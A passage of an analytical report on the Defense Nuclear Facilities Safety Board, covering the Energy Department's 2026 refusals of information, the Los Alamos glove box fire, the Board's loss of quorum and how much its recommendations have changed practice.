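| Meetings on infrastructure priorities | 2 June | Pre-decisional, and largely about other facilities |
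| Technical reviews behind two permanent safety exemptions at Pantex | 2 June | "Strictly for internal purposes" |
| Meetings of the subcritical experiments council | 2 June | Outcome of an "internal review" |
| Schedules of subcritical experiments | 2 June | Beyond the Board's "mission and operational focus" |

Lee also reported constructive denials, which are requests that the Department had left unanswered for so long that the Board counted them as refused. Nine of these came from the Board's staff. They had asked for draft changes to the Department's radiation protection rule and a memorandum about removing from its rules the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. They had also asked for a finished study of the production of plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. Another request was for a list of regulations that the Department might allow to expire.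 The Department had not supplied the list when it issued a rule in May that added expiry provisions to several regulations.

The Department had missed five more reporting requirements since January, and the Board counted these as constructive denials too. The Department owed the Board annual figures on preventing accidental chain reactions, a progress report on the Savannah River tritium plants, a response to the Pantex investigation, information on its revision of nuclear safety standards, and an answer to the April letter. It had met three other requirements in the same period. The Department did not immediately comment on the July report, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026).

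### The electrical testers at Pantex

NNSA halted the tester review on 11 March, the day McConnell and Sosson signed the memorandum. It told the Board's staff that it was pausing its support, including the supply of documents, while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. Four months later, it had not given the Board an answer.

NNSA had a real legal question to consider, because the Board's remit excludes the safety of the weapons themselves and the testers check safety components inside them. But the plant's own safety basis counts the testers among the measures that keep its operations safe, so they seem to be part of the work of assembling and dismantling weapons, which the Board does oversee. Even if they were a borderline case, the sentence after the exclusion in the statute gives the Board "access to any information on atomic weapons" that it needs for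 its functions. McConnell and Sosson cited the exclusion several times but never mentioned that sentence.

Lee reported no fault in the testers, and the Board's staff had not finished their work, so none of this shows that the testers are unsafe. But the Department lost an independent check on equipment that connects to nuclear explosives, at a plant where the Board had recently found weaknesses in quality control of safety components.

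### The Department's reasons and the two exceptions

McConnell and Sosson argued that the Board had no authority over the subjects in question, not that its staff lacked security clearances. In their view, the Board could review only standards that already applied, not drafts, and had no authority over non-nuclear or non-defense buildings. They added that the Department had to protect its own independence and the privileges of the President and the Secretary.

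The argument about jurisdiction has some merit. The Board has a right of access so that it can carry out its statutory responsibilities, which cover only defense nuclear facilities. If its staff asked for the accounts of an ordinary office block, the Department could reasonably object. But under section 2286c the Board decides what information it needs, and neither exception mentions disputes over jurisdiction. To use the need-to-know exception, the Department would have to argue that nobody at the Board needs the information because the subject is outside the Board's remit. The exception's wording, "any person" and "the duties of such person", fits a decision about one employee much better than one about a whole agency.

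NNSA relied on the limit to defense nuclear facilities when it blacked out parts of the Nevada reports. Buildings on one site can share hazards and emergency services, so information about one may matter for the safety of another. Lee told Congress that the redactions hid information the Board's staff needed to judge conditions at the nuclear facilities. Only someone who has seen the full reports can check this claim, which is a good reason not to let the Department decide what to redact.

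The Department's refusal to share drafts is harder to defend. Congress had told the Board to keep deliberative information confidential, which implies that the Board receives it. The Board also needs to see plans for new designs while many decisions are still open. Officials may well speak less freely in front of a critic, but Congress addressed this by restricting what the Board can publish. Executive privilege is a weak justification too, since McConnell and Sosson themselves described the Board as part of the executive branch, and showing it a draft does not release the draft to Congress or the public.

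None of the eight explicit denials was based on a missing clearance. NNSA came closest to making a need-to-know argument about the schedules of subcritical experiments, but it had regularly sent those schedules to the Board's staff until February 2025.

McConnell and Sosson revived only part of Order 140.1. They acknowledged that the Board's mission covers employees and contractors, and they did not try to exclude facilities by hazard category. Congress had settled both points explicitly in 2019. McConnell and Sosson did return to the older position on drafts, which Congress had addressed less directly.

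### Who could have enforced the duty

Some Department officials argued that the Department owed the Board no answers while the Board lacked a quorum, but that can't fully explain the five missed requirements, because two dated from 2022 and 2023, before the quorum was lost. More probably, the Department ignored the Board because it could do so with few consequences. It was trying to increase production and rewrite its safety rules quickly, and answering the Board takes staff time and can lead to more questions.

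The Secretary could have ended most of the refusals by telling his staff to comply, and the Board's letters to him in 2020 had that effect. But the legal duty to comply is also his, so this remedy works only when he is willing to use it.

In theory, the Board could use a subpoena to get around the Secretary. However, the statute provides for court orders against a "person" who refuses to comply, and does not specify whether that includes the Secretary. Only the Board can apply for such an order, which may have been difficult without a quorum. Nuclear News reported that the previous acting chair, before leaving in October 2025, delegated to senior staff the power to issue reporting requirements. The statute does not let staff sign subpoenas. A lawsuit would also set two parts of the executive branch against each other, and the President could tell them to settle it out of court.

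The contractors might be easier to subpoena. Companies run Pantex and Sandia for NNSA, and the Board's staff had asked those two sites for 29 of the 33 documents in the tester review. But the companies depend on NNSA for their contracts and would be reluctant to defy it, especially over classified material.

Congress has the most power over the Department, but it is slow. It took 19 months to amend the statute after Order 140.1, and the Department took another six to replace the order. Another amendment that only restated the right of access would probably achieve little, since the Department was already disregarding the last one. Congress could instead withhold money until the Department answered, or penalize it for missing a reporting requirement.

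Congress could also close a gap in the reporting rules. The Secretary has to explain a refusal to Congress only if he denies a written request under one of the two exceptions. Officials can therefore withhold information by keeping a request under review, without clearly triggering that duty. The Board can report such cases as constructive denials, but it cannot make the Secretary explain them. If the statute treated a request as denied after 30 days without an answer, and required the Secretary to justify every denial to Congress, he would have had to give a reason for halting the tester review.

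## Publication and reports to Congress

The Board cannot punish the Department for refusing its advice, so the 1988 law relies on pressure from others. The Board describes a safety problem in public, and someone with influence over the Department, such as a member of Congress, asks the Secretary what he is doing about it. He then has to fix the problem or defend his refusal to people who control his budget, which gives him a reason to fix it if defending the refusal would be harder.

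Publicity may also work before a report is published, since a plant manager who expects a problem to appear in next week's report may fix it first. Such repairs leave almost no public record, so it is easy to credit publicity with results that nobody can check.

### What the Board publishes

The Board has to publish its recommendations, but it publishes most of its other work by choice, including letters to the Department and technical reports by its staff. One letter, *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (DNFSB, 2026), warned that some contractors had carried on significant weapons work during a government shutdown with little day-to-day federal oversight. One staff report (DNFSB, 2025) examined a draft safety analysis for the Los Alamos plutonium building that relied on the fire suppression system for new safety functions.

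The Board's most frequent publications are its resident inspectors' weekly reports. It produced 249 of them in fiscal 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor. At sites without resident inspectors, a staff engineer may write a monthly report instead. These are memos to the Board's technical director, and the Board posts them online.

| Publication | Main recipient | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Secretary of Energy | Board must publish it, unless classified |
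| Letter | Secretary or senior officials | No specific duty to publish |
| Staff technical report | Board and Department | No specific duty to publish |
| Weekly or monthly site report | Board's technical director | No specific duty to publish |
| Annual report | Six committees of Congress | Board must send it to Congress |
| Report on denied information | Defence committees | Board must send it every six months |

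Anyone can request the Board's unpublished records under the Freedom of Information Act. But the requester has to know roughly what to ask for, and a weekly report becomes less useful while they wait for it.

### Who reads the reports and what they can do

Congress has the most direct power over the Department. Its committees can hold hearings, change the law, and cut the Department's funding or attach conditions to it. Few members are likely to read 249 weekly reports, so Congress depends on others to pick out the important ones.

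Much of the publicity for the Board's findings comes from the trade press. On 29 May 2026, the Board's inspectors at Los Alamos reported that NNSA's field office, which oversees the laboratory's contractor, had only about 75% of its staff and expected to lose more. ExchangeMonitor published *DNFSB inspectors raise concerns over NNSA staffing at Los Alamos* (2026) on 23 June. ExchangeMonitor requires a subscription, but the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against weapons work at the laboratory, reposted the article publicly.

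Local newspapers also use the reports to get answers from the plants. *Workers contaminated at Los Alamos National Laboratory as glovebox window removed* (Mencinger, 2026) started from a Board report about a smouldering electromagnet under a glove box. A laboratory spokesperson then said that roughly 250 workers had left that wing of the building. *‘Near miss’ incident reported at nuclear waste site near Carlsbad* (Carlsbad Current-Argus, 2024) quoted a monthly report that described significant incidents continuing at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste repository in New Mexico, even after the plant had stopped work in April to address safety.

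Members of Congress sometimes question the Board directly. In February 2014 a truck caught fire underground at the same repository, and nine days later a radiation leak contaminated 17 workers. New Mexico's two senators asked the Board about the accidents. Its chairman, Peter Winokur, replied that the fire had been preventable and the initial response to the leak unsatisfactory (Insurance Journal, 2014). His reply gave the senators an independent account to compare with the Department's.

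### The glove box fire at Los Alamos

On 15 June 2026, workers in the Los Alamos plutonium building were testing the heat treatment of clean resin, of a kind used to recover americium, a radioactive metal. They programmed a furnace inside a glove box and left it running, as their permit allowed. When they returned, they saw smoke, then flames. They shut down the furnace and set off the alarm, people left the area in an orderly way, and the fire burned itself out. No one was injured and no contamination spread, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for that week. The resin should not have ignited at the programmed temperature, and the inspectors did not know the cause of the fire.

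The count of four preventable fires came from these inspectors, not from a formal recommendation. In DNFSB's next *Activity Report* (2026), dated 26 June, they linked the fire to three others, in January 2023, November 2023 and March 2025. Most of the glove boxes lack automatic fire suppression. Since about 2017, the laboratory has instead used fire hazard evaluations, in which a specialist works out what could burn and what precautions to take. In three of the four cases, the laboratory had changed the work without evaluating the new fire hazards.

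Water can be dangerous in this building too, because it slows neutrons and can help plutonium sustain a chain reaction. ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos glovebox fire sprinklers could cause criticality, safety watchdog says* (2024) described a plan to limit fires inside some glove boxes so they would not set off the building's sprinklers and let water into a damaged box. The danger from water makes preventing fires more important. A rule against starting altered work without a new evaluation would probably add little burden.

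News of the fire spread slowly. ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos investigating furnace glovebox fire inside plutonium facility* (2026) appeared on 5 July. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) followed on 30 July, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, reposted the Nuclear Newswire story. The Albuquerque Journal published Horwath's article on 1 August, nearly seven weeks after the fire. The newspaper's summary presented the count of four fires as a warning to Congress, but the Board's July report to Congress was about access to information and did not mention the fire.

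By 26 June, workers had changed the gloves on the box and taken samples from inside it, and the box was still out of service. The inspectors had also raised the missing evaluations with the laboratory's managers. This all happened before the first press report, so the coverage cannot have caused it. The inspectors reported no change in how the laboratory reviews altered work. Their 26 June report was still the latest one online on 30 July, because the Board had stopped posting the inspectors' reports.

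The earlier fires are better evidence about the effect of publicity, because the inspectors had described each of them in a public weekly report. In November 2023 there was a flash and a fire while workers were pulverising old material. In March 2025 a saw blade threw sparks and caught fire during a job that had no fire hazard evaluation of its own. The June fire, fifteen months later, also followed an unevaluated change, so three rounds of publication had not fixed the problem.

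Pressure from the inspectors may have had more effect on housekeeping. They reported poor control of combustible materials in March 2025, and conditions then improved for a time. By March 2026 conditions were getting worse again, and this time the laboratory's own managers identified the trend, according to DNFSB (2026). The timing suggests the inspectors' criticism helped, but they also talk to managers directly, so a private warning might have worked as well. In the same week, the Department's own overseers at NNSA's field office rejected a glove box fire hazard evaluation because it had not adequately identified or analysed the hazards. The inspectors would soon describe that office as short of staff.

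### Near misses and letters at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The repository narrowly avoided two accidents in August 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026). The article appeared on 23 October and drew on a September report by the Board's staff, so at least some of their findings were still reaching the press. But the article came too late to have prompted anything the contractor fixed in August or September.

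A contractor may act quickly without press attention, as one did after a near miss the year before. In August 2025, a 35-pound counterweight broke off part of the ventilation system and fell about 25 feet to the floor. The contractor secured the fan, put up barricades, began considering tethers or netting, and entered the event in the Department's own reporting system. It had already taken these steps when DNFSB (2025) described them in a monthly report.

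The evidence that the Board's letters had influence is clearer at the repository. In May 2024 the Board questioned whether monitors that detect airborne radioactivity would work in air containing soot and salt. Six months later, the Department promised to collect data on their reliability. In March 2026 the contractor gave the Board's staff preliminary test plans that responded to the letter, according to DNFSB's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). The letter changed what the contractor did, although after 22 months the result was still only a plan for tests. This is weaker evidence that publicity mattered, because a private letter making the same technical point might have had the same result.

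In June 2025, another letter raised concerns about the reliability of the shafts and hoists that workers would use to escape from underground. The Department briefed the Board on these that September, according to DNFSB's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) Report for September 2025* (2025). From May 2026, problems with two ageing hoists and other equipment stopped waste disposal and mining for nearly two months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP resumes operations after hoist failures as DOE, New Mexico talk* (2026). The Board had publicly identified a serious weakness and discussed it with the Department, but this did not prevent the breakdown.

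A fair test of publicity's effect would compare problems the Board publishes with similar ones it raises only in private. The classified cases might allow this comparison, but outsiders cannot see them.

### What the Board cannot publish

The duty to publish recommendations does not apply to classified information, and it is subject to the Secretary's rules on some sensitive but unclassified nuclear information. The Secretary therefore has some control over what the public sees, even though publicity is supposed to put pressure on the Secretary.

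The ban on disclosing deliberative information limits the Board further. If its staff see a draft safety rule and think it is dangerous, the Board can object to the Department but cannot publish the draft. By the time the public can read the rule, the Department may have already made its decision, which is then harder to change.

In July 2026 the Board stopped posting weekly, monthly and other technical reports while it worked with the Department on a "document sensitivity review process", according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Two months earlier, the Board had launched a new website as part of an effort to improve transparency, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB touts revamped public website* (2026). The review may have a sound security reason, because details that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined.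 But a slow review delays criticism of the Department, and the law sets no deadline for posting these reports.

The Board can publish less when it is denied information, even if no one censors it. After NNSA halted the tester review at Pantex, the Board had no findings to publish and could tell Congress only that NNSA had stopped cooperating. A dispute over documents is also harder to make into a news story than a fire is. Neugeboren's article on the Board's lost access in Nevada came out on 23 November, more than four months after the Board reported the denials.

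### What the Board must report to Congress

The statute requires an annual report to the six committees that also receive the Secretary's reasons for rejecting a recommendation. The Board must submit it when the President submits his budget, which is when the committees start to consider the Department's spending. It must cover the Board's activities and all its recommendations from the previous year. It must also assess three things:

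- improvements in the safety of defense nuclear facilities
- improvements that resulted from the Board's work
- safety problems that remain

The second assessment is the closest thing to an official answer on whether the Board's advice works. But the Board is judging its own influence and has an interest in a good result. A committee that wanted better evidence could ask the Department's inspector general or GAO to check some of the improvements the Board claims.

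The annual report can also arrive too late to help in a current dispute. DNFSB's *Reports to Congress* dates the 34th annual report to March 2024 and the 35th to July 2025, 16 months later.

Congress has tried to stop the White House from quietly softening what the Board tells lawmakers. When the Board sends the President or his budget office a legislative proposal or material for its annual report, it must send the congressional committees a copy at the same time. A separate law requires the Board to tell Congress, within ten days of the President's budget, whether that budget requests enough money for the Board to do its job.

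### How Congress has responded

Congress changes the Board's powers mostly through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the armed forces and the nuclear weapons programme. The Board lists 15 acts that amended its 1988 statute, 14 of them defence authorisation acts. The armed services committees, which write these acts, want the plants to be safe but also want warheads delivered on time.

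Congress has both constrained and strengthened the Board. In 2013 it allowed the Department of Energy to review draft recommendations privately, and it has capped the Board's staff at the equivalent of 130 full-time employees. In 2019 it strengthened the Board's access to information, and six months later the Department replaced its order restricting that access. In 2021 Congress directed the Board and the Department to write an agreement on how they would work together. The 2019 amendment is the best evidence that public conflict can change the Department's conduct, although the change required a new law.

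The 2026 denials continued into late November, when Neugeboren reported that the Board still lacked full access in Nevada. Lee had sent the July report to Congress, and the Department had not replied to it when ExchangeMonitor asked. Congress could respond through the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, which POGO (2026), a group that investigates government misconduct, described as "almost done". It is unclear whether the bill addresses the denials. The White House had asked for $45 million for the Board in fiscal 2027, up from the $42 million Congress provided in 2026. More money would pay for staff but would not make the Department answer their questions.

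Campaign groups have tried to pressure Congress. Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety (CCNS), a New Mexico group, published a sample letter in August and asked supporters to contact their representatives. CCNS's *DOE Again Denies Access to DNFSB at Nuclear Weapons Facilities* (2026) claimed that the public "rose up" in 2018 and 2024 and successfully demanded that the Department follow the law. The change in the law after 2018 fits this claim, but the Board was also objecting to the Department's order, and CCNS offers no evidence that the protests were decisive. For 2024, it identifies no decision that the Department reversed.

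The denials in Lee's July report concerned documents, databases, meetings and cooperation with reviews, not entry to the plants, so CCNS also overstates the current problem when it accuses the Department of denying the Board access to the weapons facilities themselves. The Board's staff could still speak in public after the Board suspended its regular reports. Its technical director, Jonathan Plaue, briefed a committee of the New Mexico legislature on 13 August.

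On 12 November the Arms Control Association held a briefing with Joyce Connery, the Board's former chair, and campaigners from New Mexico and Washington state. The organisers argued that revelations of unsafe work and pressure from citizens and workers had helped create independent oversight. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (Arms Control Association, 2026) warned that the Department was reversing course through Project Velocity, a programme whose purpose "appears to be" to weaken safety rules and oversight. Like CCNS, the association blamed the Board's decline partly on the White House's failure to nominate new members. CCNS held both Democratic and Republican administrations responsible for this failure.

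## Members, staff and the loss of a quorum

Campaigners worry about the empty seats because only the Board's members can issue a recommendation. Congress chose the rules for membership carefully because the Board would have to persuade people who were free to ignore its advice.

### Who may serve

The statute calls for five members who are "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", no more than three of them from the same political party. A member may not work for the Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with either, but past ties are allowed. Patricia Lee spent two decades in leadership roles at the Savannah River National Laboratory, and Thomas Summers, the acting chair until October 2025, had been a senior adviser at NNSA. If past ties were also banned, it would be hard to find members who understood the plants.

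Members serve five-year terms. Congress staggered the first five terms so that one would expire each year, which stops a new President from replacing everyone at once. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people for the President, who does not have to choose from it.

Congress funds the Board separately from the Department, so the Secretary of Energy cannot punish criticism by cutting its budget. DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) reports a staff equivalent to 112 full-time employees in fiscal 2025 and requests 120, 80 of whom would work for the technical director. Pay and benefits would take about 70% of the requested budget. Most of the technical staff have master's degrees, and many have worked on naval reactors, nuclear weapons or civilian nuclear power.

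### The conflict among members in 2018

In 2018 the Board had four of its five members and was working badly. It had commissioned a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises government agencies. The *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018) found that the Board's output of letters, reports and recommendations had dropped significantly over several years. The Department, the Board's members and others agreed that relations between the Board and the Department were the worst they had ever been. The Academy blamed a lack of trust among the members, who had also drawn the staff into their disputes.

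The Board's inspector general, who also audits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reached a similar conclusion that year. According to GAO, both assessments blamed the trouble mainly on a "divisive and dysfunctional relationship" among the members.

In August 2018 the board's acting chair, Bruce Hamilton, proposed cutting its staff from 100 full-time employees to 79. Joyce Connery cast the only vote against the plan and called it an overreach, according to Defense Daily's *DNFSB Member Connery Slams Reorg*.

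The Academy thought it unlikely that the number of letters had fallen because the plants had become safer, given their ageing buildings and growing workload. The Department's restrictive Order 140.1 can't explain a decline of several years, since it dated only from that May. The Academy also noted that three earlier reports had found the same dysfunction under different members, so a clash of personalities can't be the whole explanation.

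How members made decisions may have contributed. They often voted in writing instead of discussing proposals, and a federal open-meetings law generally required a quorum to deliberate in public. Congress relaxed this requirement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. Members may now discuss business in private if they take no vote, the Board's general counsel attends, and the Board publishes a summary within two business days.

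A year earlier, Congress had also created an executive director position to take over routine management, and had barred members from staying after their terms ended unless the Board would lose its quorum without them. Board officials told GAO that the restriction on staying was meant to ensure turnover among members who would not cooperate.

Appointing an executive director did not quickly solve the management problem. The inspector general later found that Connery, by then chair, had repeatedly "undermined" the first executive director (Barber, 2024, *DNFSB chair, members ‘undermined’ first exec director for safety watchdog*). Connery was still signing decisions about matters such as remote work and some promotions. According to ExchangeMonitor, one senior manager told the inspector general that nuclear safety came "about fourth on the list" of what the members spent time discussing.

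GAO found that by September 2025 the Board had fully addressed 36 of 41 management recommendations from outside reviewers: all 7 of GAO's own, all 19 from the inspector general and 10 of the Academy's 15. The Board's score for staff engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024.

GAO counted completed actions, though, and relied on the inspector general's own tracking for 19 of them. It did not test whether the Department had become more likely to take the Board's advice. Four of the five unfinished recommendations concerned internal matters such as staff planning and out-of-date procedures. The fifth was to fill the empty seats, which the Board cannot do itself.

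### How the Board fell to one member

The Board last had all five members in 2017. Its membership fell to three at some point in every year from 2019 to 2022, when one more departure would have left it without a quorum. The Board lost its quorum for the first time in October 2023, when a long-serving member retired.

According to DNFSB's *Press Releases*, President Biden had already announced his intention to nominate Lee in February 2023, he formally nominated her that July, and the Senate confirmed her in July 2024. Lee's arrival restored the quorum, but Connery's term was due to end that October. Biden had also nominated William White, a former head of the Department's cleanup office. The Senate Armed Services Committee had not scheduled a hearing for him by mid-July, according to ExchangeMonitor (2024), and he never joined the Board.

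Connery could stay after October because her departure would have left the Board without a quorum. She retired in January 2025, and the Board has lacked a quorum since 31 January, according to Nuclear News.

Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Acting Chair Summers enters home stretch* explained that he could not stay on as Connery had, because the Board no longer had a quorum to preserve. Congress wrote the rule against staying on to remove uncooperative members, but here it removed one of the last two. The exception for preserving a quorum protected a Board of three but not a Board of two, which needed its members even more.

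Lee has been the only member since then. She joined in 2024, but her term ends on 18 October 2027 because a five-year term starts when the previous term for that seat ends, even if the seat is empty. The slow confirmation therefore used up nearly two years of her term. She cannot have a second term, because the law allows one only to members whom the Senate confirmed more than two years into their first, and it confirmed her about three months before that point.

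President Trump had not nominated anyone to the Board by late October 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor (2025). Summers said he understood that the White House was vetting a couple of people. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a network of campaign groups, wrote that the Board had sent the President a list of possible nominees from both parties (ANA, 2025), but Board officials told GAO that they do not offer nominations. ExchangeMonitor reported that Lee was still alone on the Board in May 2026, and the Arms Control Association's complaint in November suggests that the seats were still empty then.

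New members are unlikely to arrive quickly. Summers said he and Lee had each waited roughly two years between the White House's first call and Senate confirmation. At that pace, anyone the White House approached in October 2025 would arrive just as Lee's term ended. Lee could stay past the end of her term only if two other members had joined by then and the Board needed her to keep its quorum.

### The emergency rule

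Congress did plan for a short loss of quorum. For up to a year, the chair may use most of the Board's powers in consultation with another member. Recommendations and formal investigations have stricter conditions:

1. The chair must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of losing the quorum.
2. The chair must then wait another 30 days before acting.
3. Another member must agree to the recommendation or investigation.
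4. The chair must report it to the committees within 30 days.

A Board of two can work under this rule. When the Board issued its Los Alamos transport recommendation in January 2024, Connery and Summers were the only members, so they must have relied on it. Summers and Lee could also have issued recommendations from about April 2025 until Summers left in October, but they issued none. The Board therefore stopped using its main power, issuing recommendations, before it had too few members to do so.

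A Board of one cannot use the rule for emergency recommendations. If Lee is the chair, there is no other member to agree with her, and if she is not, nobody holds the power to make an emergency recommendation. It is unclear whether she is the chair. Nuclear News called her the acting chair, but she signed her April 2026 letter to the Secretary as "Board Member". Under the statute, the President names the chair, and the vice chair fills in if that post is empty.

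The year also ran out at the end of January 2026, so appointing a second member would not bring the rule back into effect. The Board therefore needs two more members before it can issue another recommendation.

| Power | Three members | Two members, within a year of losing the quorum | One member, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a recommendation | Yes | If both agree | No |
| Open a formal investigation | Yes | If both agree | No |
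| Set a reporting requirement | Yes | Chair, after consulting the other member | Yes, according to the Board |
| Hold a hearing | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Review and inspect plants through staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear whether the Board can hold hearings without a quorum. The statute says that fewer than three members "may hold hearings", but Board officials told GAO that they would lose this power.

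### Whether the Department still has to answer

The Board prepared for Summers's departure. Between 10 and 17 October 2025, it set three new reporting requirements, including an annual briefing on safety systems at the Los Alamos plutonium building. It then told the Secretary that Summers would delegate the power to set more reporting requirements, and reminded the Secretary of his duty to cooperate (DNFSB, 2025).

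By that autumn, Department officials had told GAO that the Board's status did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it. But by the following April, some of the Department's career officials were citing the missing quorum as their reason for not answering certain requests. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate "is not contingent upon the Board maintaining quorum".

Lee has the better argument on access to information. The statute makes the Board an "independent establishment" and requires the Secretary to cooperate with it. The quorum rule limits what the members can do, but the agency and its staff still exist without a quorum. The Department's memorandum of March 2026 did not mention the quorum.

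The Department has a stronger case on some of the reporting requirements. The five it missed in the first half of 2026 differ in their legal basis. Two date from before the Board lost its quorum. Summers and Lee made the third, for a response to the Pantex investigation, during the emergency year. The last two, on changes to safety standards and on the access dispute, date from March and April 2026, when the emergency year was over and the Board had one member.

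For those two requirements, the Board depends on the powers that Summers delegated. The statute lets a chair delegate functions such as hiring and spending, but gives the Board as a whole the power to set reporting requirements. Lee maintains that the delegation is lawful. The Department could reasonably dispute that, but it would still have to answer the three older requirements.

According to Lee, the number of unanswered staff requests had grown "since October 2025", the month Summers left. Board officials had warned GAO that the Department might take their letters less seriously without a full set of experts behind them. The timing fits that warning, but the Department was also pushing to increase production, and it had begun stalling on the underground laboratory in Nevada before Summers left.

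### How an appointer can stop the advice

The President appoints both the Board's members and the Secretary they advise. A President can block new recommendations to the Secretary by leaving seats empty. The Secretary then has no rejections to explain to Congress. A company that appoints its own advisers could do the same.

Congress has tried to put some pressure on the President to nominate members. Within 180 days of the end of a member's term, he must either nominate a successor or send the Senate Armed Services Committee his reasons for not doing so and a plan to nominate someone within 90 days. For Summers's seat, the 180-day deadline fell in mid-April 2026. But a President who misses the 90 days need only send another report, and can do so every 90 days. The 180 days also start only when a term expires, so a resignation partway through a term does not trigger the requirement.

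The Board loses the same powers whether a President leaves its seats empty on purpose or by neglect, and the vacancies do not prove that anyone set out to silence it. It first lost its quorum under Biden, who had already chosen a new member, but the Senate was slow to confirm her. Trump's White House has asked Congress for more money and staff for the Board than it has now.

Congress could let members stay until their successors arrive, though this would also keep the uncooperative members it wanted to remove. It could define a quorum as a majority of the members in office, but then a single member could issue advice that is supposed to carry the authority of five experts from both parties. A more limited change would let members stay whenever the Board has three or fewer members, and let two members act together while the vacancies last. Under those rules, Summers could have stayed, and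 he and Lee could still issue recommendations.

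## What the Board's recommendations changed

The Board has issued 63 recommendations since 1990, nearly half of them in the first five years. The most recent, on transport at Los Alamos, came in January 2024. As of July 2026, the Department of Energy listed 60 of the 63 as closed and three as open.

| Years | Recommendations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 31 | 6.2 |
| 1995–2012 | 26 | 1.4 |
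| 2013–July 2026 | 6 | 0.4 |

### Why the number fell

The drop in recommendations after 1994 is not very worrying. Outsiders had barely examined the plants for four decades, so the Board started with a long backlog. Some problems also disappeared when facilities closed. Five of the first 31 recommendations concerned Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant in Colorado that the Department has since demolished, and others concerned reactors at Savannah River that no longer run.

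The early recommendations were often narrow, too. In 1992 the Board issued two about whether one production line at Savannah River was ready to operate. DNFSB's *Safety Management* (1995), the text of Recommendation 95-2, replaced two earlier recommendations with one that covered every site. A simple count gives a recommendation about one production line the same weight as one about the whole weapons complex.

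The drop after 2012 is harder to explain. The Board may have switched to quicker tools, such as reporting requirements. Between January and early August 2019 it set four of these and issued two recommendations, according to the Department of Energy's log of correspondence. However, its letters had also declined by 2018, and the National Academy of Public Administration doubted that safer plants were the reason.

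More probably, the members had become less able to agree. They issued no recommendations from 2016 to 2018, a period that includes some of their worst infighting. They may also have been more cautious, because the private draft stage that Congress added in 2013 could discourage useful recommendations as easily as weak ones.

### Acceptance, closure, changed practice and safety

Separate evidence is needed to show that a recommendation was accepted, that it was closed, that it changed practice and that it improved safety. A Secretary can accept a recommendation and then do very little, the Board can close a recommendation before the Department has finished the work, and workers can change how they do a job without making accidents less frequent.

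Acceptance is the easiest of these to count, but a high rate can mislead. An adviser could reach 100% without changing anything by asking only for what the recipient already plans to do, and may do far more good by asking for ten difficult things and getting four. The Department's acceptance letters often described work it had already started, so it would probably have done some of the recommended work without the Board.

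The Board closes a recommendation when it judges that the recommendation no longer needs tracking. It has closed some because the Department had dealt with the problem, and others because a newer recommendation had replaced them or because the Board trusted the Department's plans.

The Department of Energy has also counted commitments, the individual steps in its implementation plans. By May 2009 it had completed 271 of 329 commitments (82%) under nine recommendations, according to its *Recommendation Commitments Performance Report by Recommendation* (2009). Fifteen commitments were overdue, ten of them under one recommendation about ventilation systems that keep radioactive material inside buildings.

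The Department can complete a commitment just by producing a document. In Recommendation 2009-1, the Board asked the Department for a policy on using numerical estimates of risk. The Department revised its safety policy, wrote a technical standard, set up a working group and developed a training course, as Kenneth Fletcher reported in the trade publication NS&D Monitor. These steps completed the plan, but we can't tell from them whether engineers then made better decisions about risk.

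Greater safety is the hardest change to establish, because a clean accident record proves little. Sometimes a reasonable substitute can be measured, such as the amount of plutonium left in leaking tanks. For management reforms, the available figures mostly cover injuries and minor incidents, which may have little to do with the risk of a major release.

### A yardstick from transport safety

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and, like the Board, can only recommend changes. From 1988 to 2008, the acceptance rate for its recommendations stayed between 80.5% and 82.5%, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). The rate is steady partly because it covers all past recommendations, so one year's decisions barely change it. It also counts replies that NTSB considers acceptable even if the recipient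 has not finished the work.

In 2025 alone, NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a 90% acceptable rate, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That rate excludes open recommendations, so an adviser can keep its official failure rate low by not closing the ones in dispute. NTSB closed 43 recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard that year, 36 of them as acceptable, but at the end of the year another 197 to the same agencies were still open with replies that NTSB considered unacceptable.

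InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* gives a less flattering figure for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NTSB had closed as unacceptable or replaced nearly a quarter of the recommendations it had sent the FAA over the previous 25 years. That isn't a refusal rate either, because NTSB sometimes replaces a recommendation after learning something new from another crash.

The two boards also make their requests in different circumstances. NTSB writes to federal agencies, states, companies and trade associations, usually after an accident. The Secretary of Transportation must answer within 90 days, but a private company does not have to answer. The Board has one recipient, who must answer, and it usually writes before anyone has been hurt. NTSB's requests also tend to be narrower. For example, after an engine room fire on a New York ferry, it persuaded the American Bureau of Shipping to start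 updating its rules on fuel pipes.

An agency can reject even a narrow recommendation. For example, the NTSB asked the FAA to define "aerial work" and "aerial photography" in its regulations. The FAA replied that its existing guidance was enough and that it would do nothing more.

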